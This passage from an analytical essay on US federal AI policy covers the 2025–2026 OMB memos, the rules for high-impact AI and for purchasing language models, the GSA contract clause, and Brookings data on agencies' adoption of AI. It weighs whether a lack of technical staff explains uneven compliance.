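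Trump revoked Biden's order and, on January 23, 2025, signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise its AI guidance, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued two replacement memos on April 3. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and most of the safeguards, which now apply to "high-impact" AI.

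The other memo, M-25-22, is Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Agencies must test products before buying them, as far as practicable, and write contracts that let them monitor the products afterwards. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Agencies must also convene a cross-functional team for each purchase. Vought's examples of members include experts in procurement, IT, privacy, civil rights and law, but not designers or product managers, so the team sounds more like a committee of officials than a USDS team.

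These duties are mostly firm, but the wording on staff is softer. Vought's memo on using AI says agencies "must" test high-impact systems, but they are only "strongly encouraged" to prioritise recruiting and keeping technical staff. The largest agencies must publish a strategy that covers their AI workforce, but a plan to hire people doesn't ensure that agencies will have them, especially in a year when the government was pushing technologists out.

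In December 2025 OMB added rules for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They carry out a Trump order against "woke AI". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
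- a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

A contracting officer can collect all of this without technical knowledge, but judging it is harder. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the vendor's bias tests, which might compare a model's answers to matching questions about the two political parties. Somebody then has to decide whether the questions were well chosen. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its contracting officers in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

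The General Services Administration has since gone further for its own contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a clause that takes effect October 19. It lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend the model's use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially worsens the model's performance or weakens its safeguards. The clause gives the government a strong legal position, but the right to assess models is of little use to an agency without staff to do it.

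Other instructions from 2026 are less relevant to her argument. OMB's memos don't cover national security systems, and a separate presidential memo in June pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains which prompts and outputs agencies must keep.

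### Following one duty: high-impact AI

An agency that pays benefits might want to buy software that flags suspicious claims. Under Vought's memo on using AI, a use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to government services, among other things. OMB presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact. An official who disagrees must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary.

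Whether software that flags claims counts as high-impact depends on how caseworkers use the flags, so legal analysis alone can't settle it. Having a human approve each decision does not by itself take a system out of that category. If caseworkers investigate each flagged claim from scratch, the flag may only prompt them to look. If they have four minutes per claim and nearly always reject the flagged ones, the software is in effect making the decision. Someone has to watch them work to find out which is happening, as a USDS team would in a discovery sprint.

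Agencies disagree about which AI uses are high-impact. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked similar cases as high-impact. Two offices in the Justice Department apparently gave opposite labels to the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, yet OPM advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM may be right about AI that only assists a recruiter, but each agency still has to work out whether its own system does only that.

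If the fraud software is high-impact, the agency has to test it before using it. If the vendor doesn't share its model or code, the agency can run its own cases through the software and look at the results. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 900 of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though about 85% of the flagged claims (4,950 of 5,850) are honest. An official with no training in statistics could easily accept the 95% figure and never ask what share of flagged claims are honest. To calculate that share, the agency needs past claims that it knows to be honest or fraudulent, and someone who can build a fair test from them.

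The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the software must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. A small agency whose only AI specialist worked on the software may have nobody else qualified to review the assessment.

Once caseworkers start using the software, the agency has to train them to interpret the flags and give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It also has to keep checking the software's performance, because a vendor's update or a new kind of claim could make the original test results misleading. OMB also recommends watching people use the system as one way to gather feedback, the method that exposed the fault in the VA's application form.

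Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to put these safeguards in place or stop using the system. The deadline for similar safeguards under Biden's memo was sixteen months earlier. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A shortage of staff is not a listed ground. The officer must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

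FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the requirements by the deadline. Some had, including Labor, NASA, the VA and the State Department. Others had reclassified their AI uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. An agency could have missed it because it lacked the skills, started late or had leaders with other priorities. Reclassifying can be legitimate, but it is also tempting for an agency that can't do the tests.

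Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. The inventories describe the period before the April deadline, and Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency listed it as in progress, so the figure is less damning than it looks. It does mean that agencies were using many consequential systems before they had finished documenting how they would manage the risks.

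### Which agencies are using AI, and who builds it?

The Brookings study, published in April 2026, is the broadest evidence on adoption. It combines agencies' AI inventories for 2023 to 2025 with federal job listings, OMB memos, public comments and 11 interviews with current and former employees at eight agencies. Reported uses rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. Five agencies accounted for over half of the total each year.

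| Agencies by number of employees | Average uses reported, 2024 | Average uses reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

The gap between large and small agencies' AI counts is growing, which would fit Tavoulareas's argument if large agencies also have more technical staff. But much of the gap must come from size alone. A large agency has at least fifteen times as many employees as a small one, and the VA has hundreds of times as many, so these counts don't show that small agencies lag for their size. Agencies also report their own counts and don't count consistently. Some listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and the inventories leave out DOGE's projects.

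Brookings collected federal job listings from 2016 to March 2026 and identified about 56,000 technical jobs, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. There were 318 such listings in 2024, during the AI Talent Surge, and only 160 for full-time roles from the start of 2025 to March 2026. These numbers are a better measure of demand for AI specialists than of how many the government has, because a listing may not lead to a hire, and a data scientist hired through a listing that doesn't mention AI may well work on it.

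The inventories also bear on her complaint about outsourcing. Contractors helped to develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own AI, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to finish them. Most entries give no details about development, so both explanations are uncertain. Either way, agencies need people who can judge a contractor's work.

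Langevin comes closest to testing whether capacity explains compliance. She compares four agencies' published plans for following M-25-21. Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, the General Services Administration has an AI safety team to review them, and Labor has an impact-assessment form. A small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its waiver policy and its governance body's procedures. It told FedScoop that its funding and staffing "pressures" extended well beyond its AI work.

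Langevin concludes that if agencies design their own procedures, their safeguards will depend on resources rather than need. Some chief AI officers have dedicated staff, while others also hold unrelated jobs. The government also lost 317,000 workers in 2025 and cut Homeland Security's AI Corps.

Her explanation is plausible, but four plans are too few to establish it, and an agency with a good plan may not carry it out well. Homeland Security is one of her stronger examples, yet two of its agencies disagreed about what counts as high-impact. Their disagreement seems to reflect unclear rules or different incentives more than a lack of skill.

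### Other explanations for weak implementation

The Trump administration mostly blames process for agencies' slow adoption of AI. When the White House (2025) announced the April memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal Chief Information Officer, cited "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Brookings partly supports this explanation, noting that agencies' security approvals assess a product at one point in time, although AI products change often, and that approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months.

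Tavoulareas would agree with much of this, since she counts procurement and outdated rules among the root causes. Capable staff can find the flexibility that a rule already allows, as they eventually did with user research, but they can't repeal the Paperwork Reduction Act. Lighter process wouldn't make up for missing skills, either. The benefits agency would get its fraud software sooner but still not know how many honest people the software flags.

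Her account also partly covers risk aversion, because she and Pham stress the importance of backing from senior leaders. Technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot told Brookings that they needed a supervisor who gave them room to experiment. Without that support, even good technologists may choose the safe, conventional option. Brookings adds that staff may be wary of AI because DOGE tied it to job cuts, a wariness that hiring more engineers would not fix.

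Funding seems to be a bigger gap in her argument, since she focuses more on wasted money than on insufficient funding. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the money becomes available, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund to provide more flexible money, but the application is demanding, agencies generally have to repay what they receive, and the fund's authority recently lapsed for two months. A skilled team could make a better case for money but would still depend on Congress to provide it.

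Low public trust explains less. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% four years earlier, according to Pew figures that Brookings cites. But agencies' reported uses of AI grew fivefold in two years, so distrust has evidently not stopped them from adopting it. Distrust may matter more for systems that decide on benefits or policing, where one serious error could turn people against the whole programme. Better testing would reduce that risk, but some people would still rather deal with a person.

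Governing by order also has weaknesses. Much of Biden's structure survived the change of president, partly because Congress had already required some of it. The AI in Government Act requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories. The detailed safeguards are easier to undo because they are mainly in a memo that another OMB director could replace. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so if the fraud software wrongly flagged a claimant, they could not rely on the memo to challenge a missing impact assessment.

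Tavoulareas's argument doesn't directly address this, and capable staff would not solve it. A statute could make the safeguards harder to withdraw and give people a way to enforce them. But it would not ensure that agencies could carry them out, as OPM's long delays under the AI in Government Act showed.
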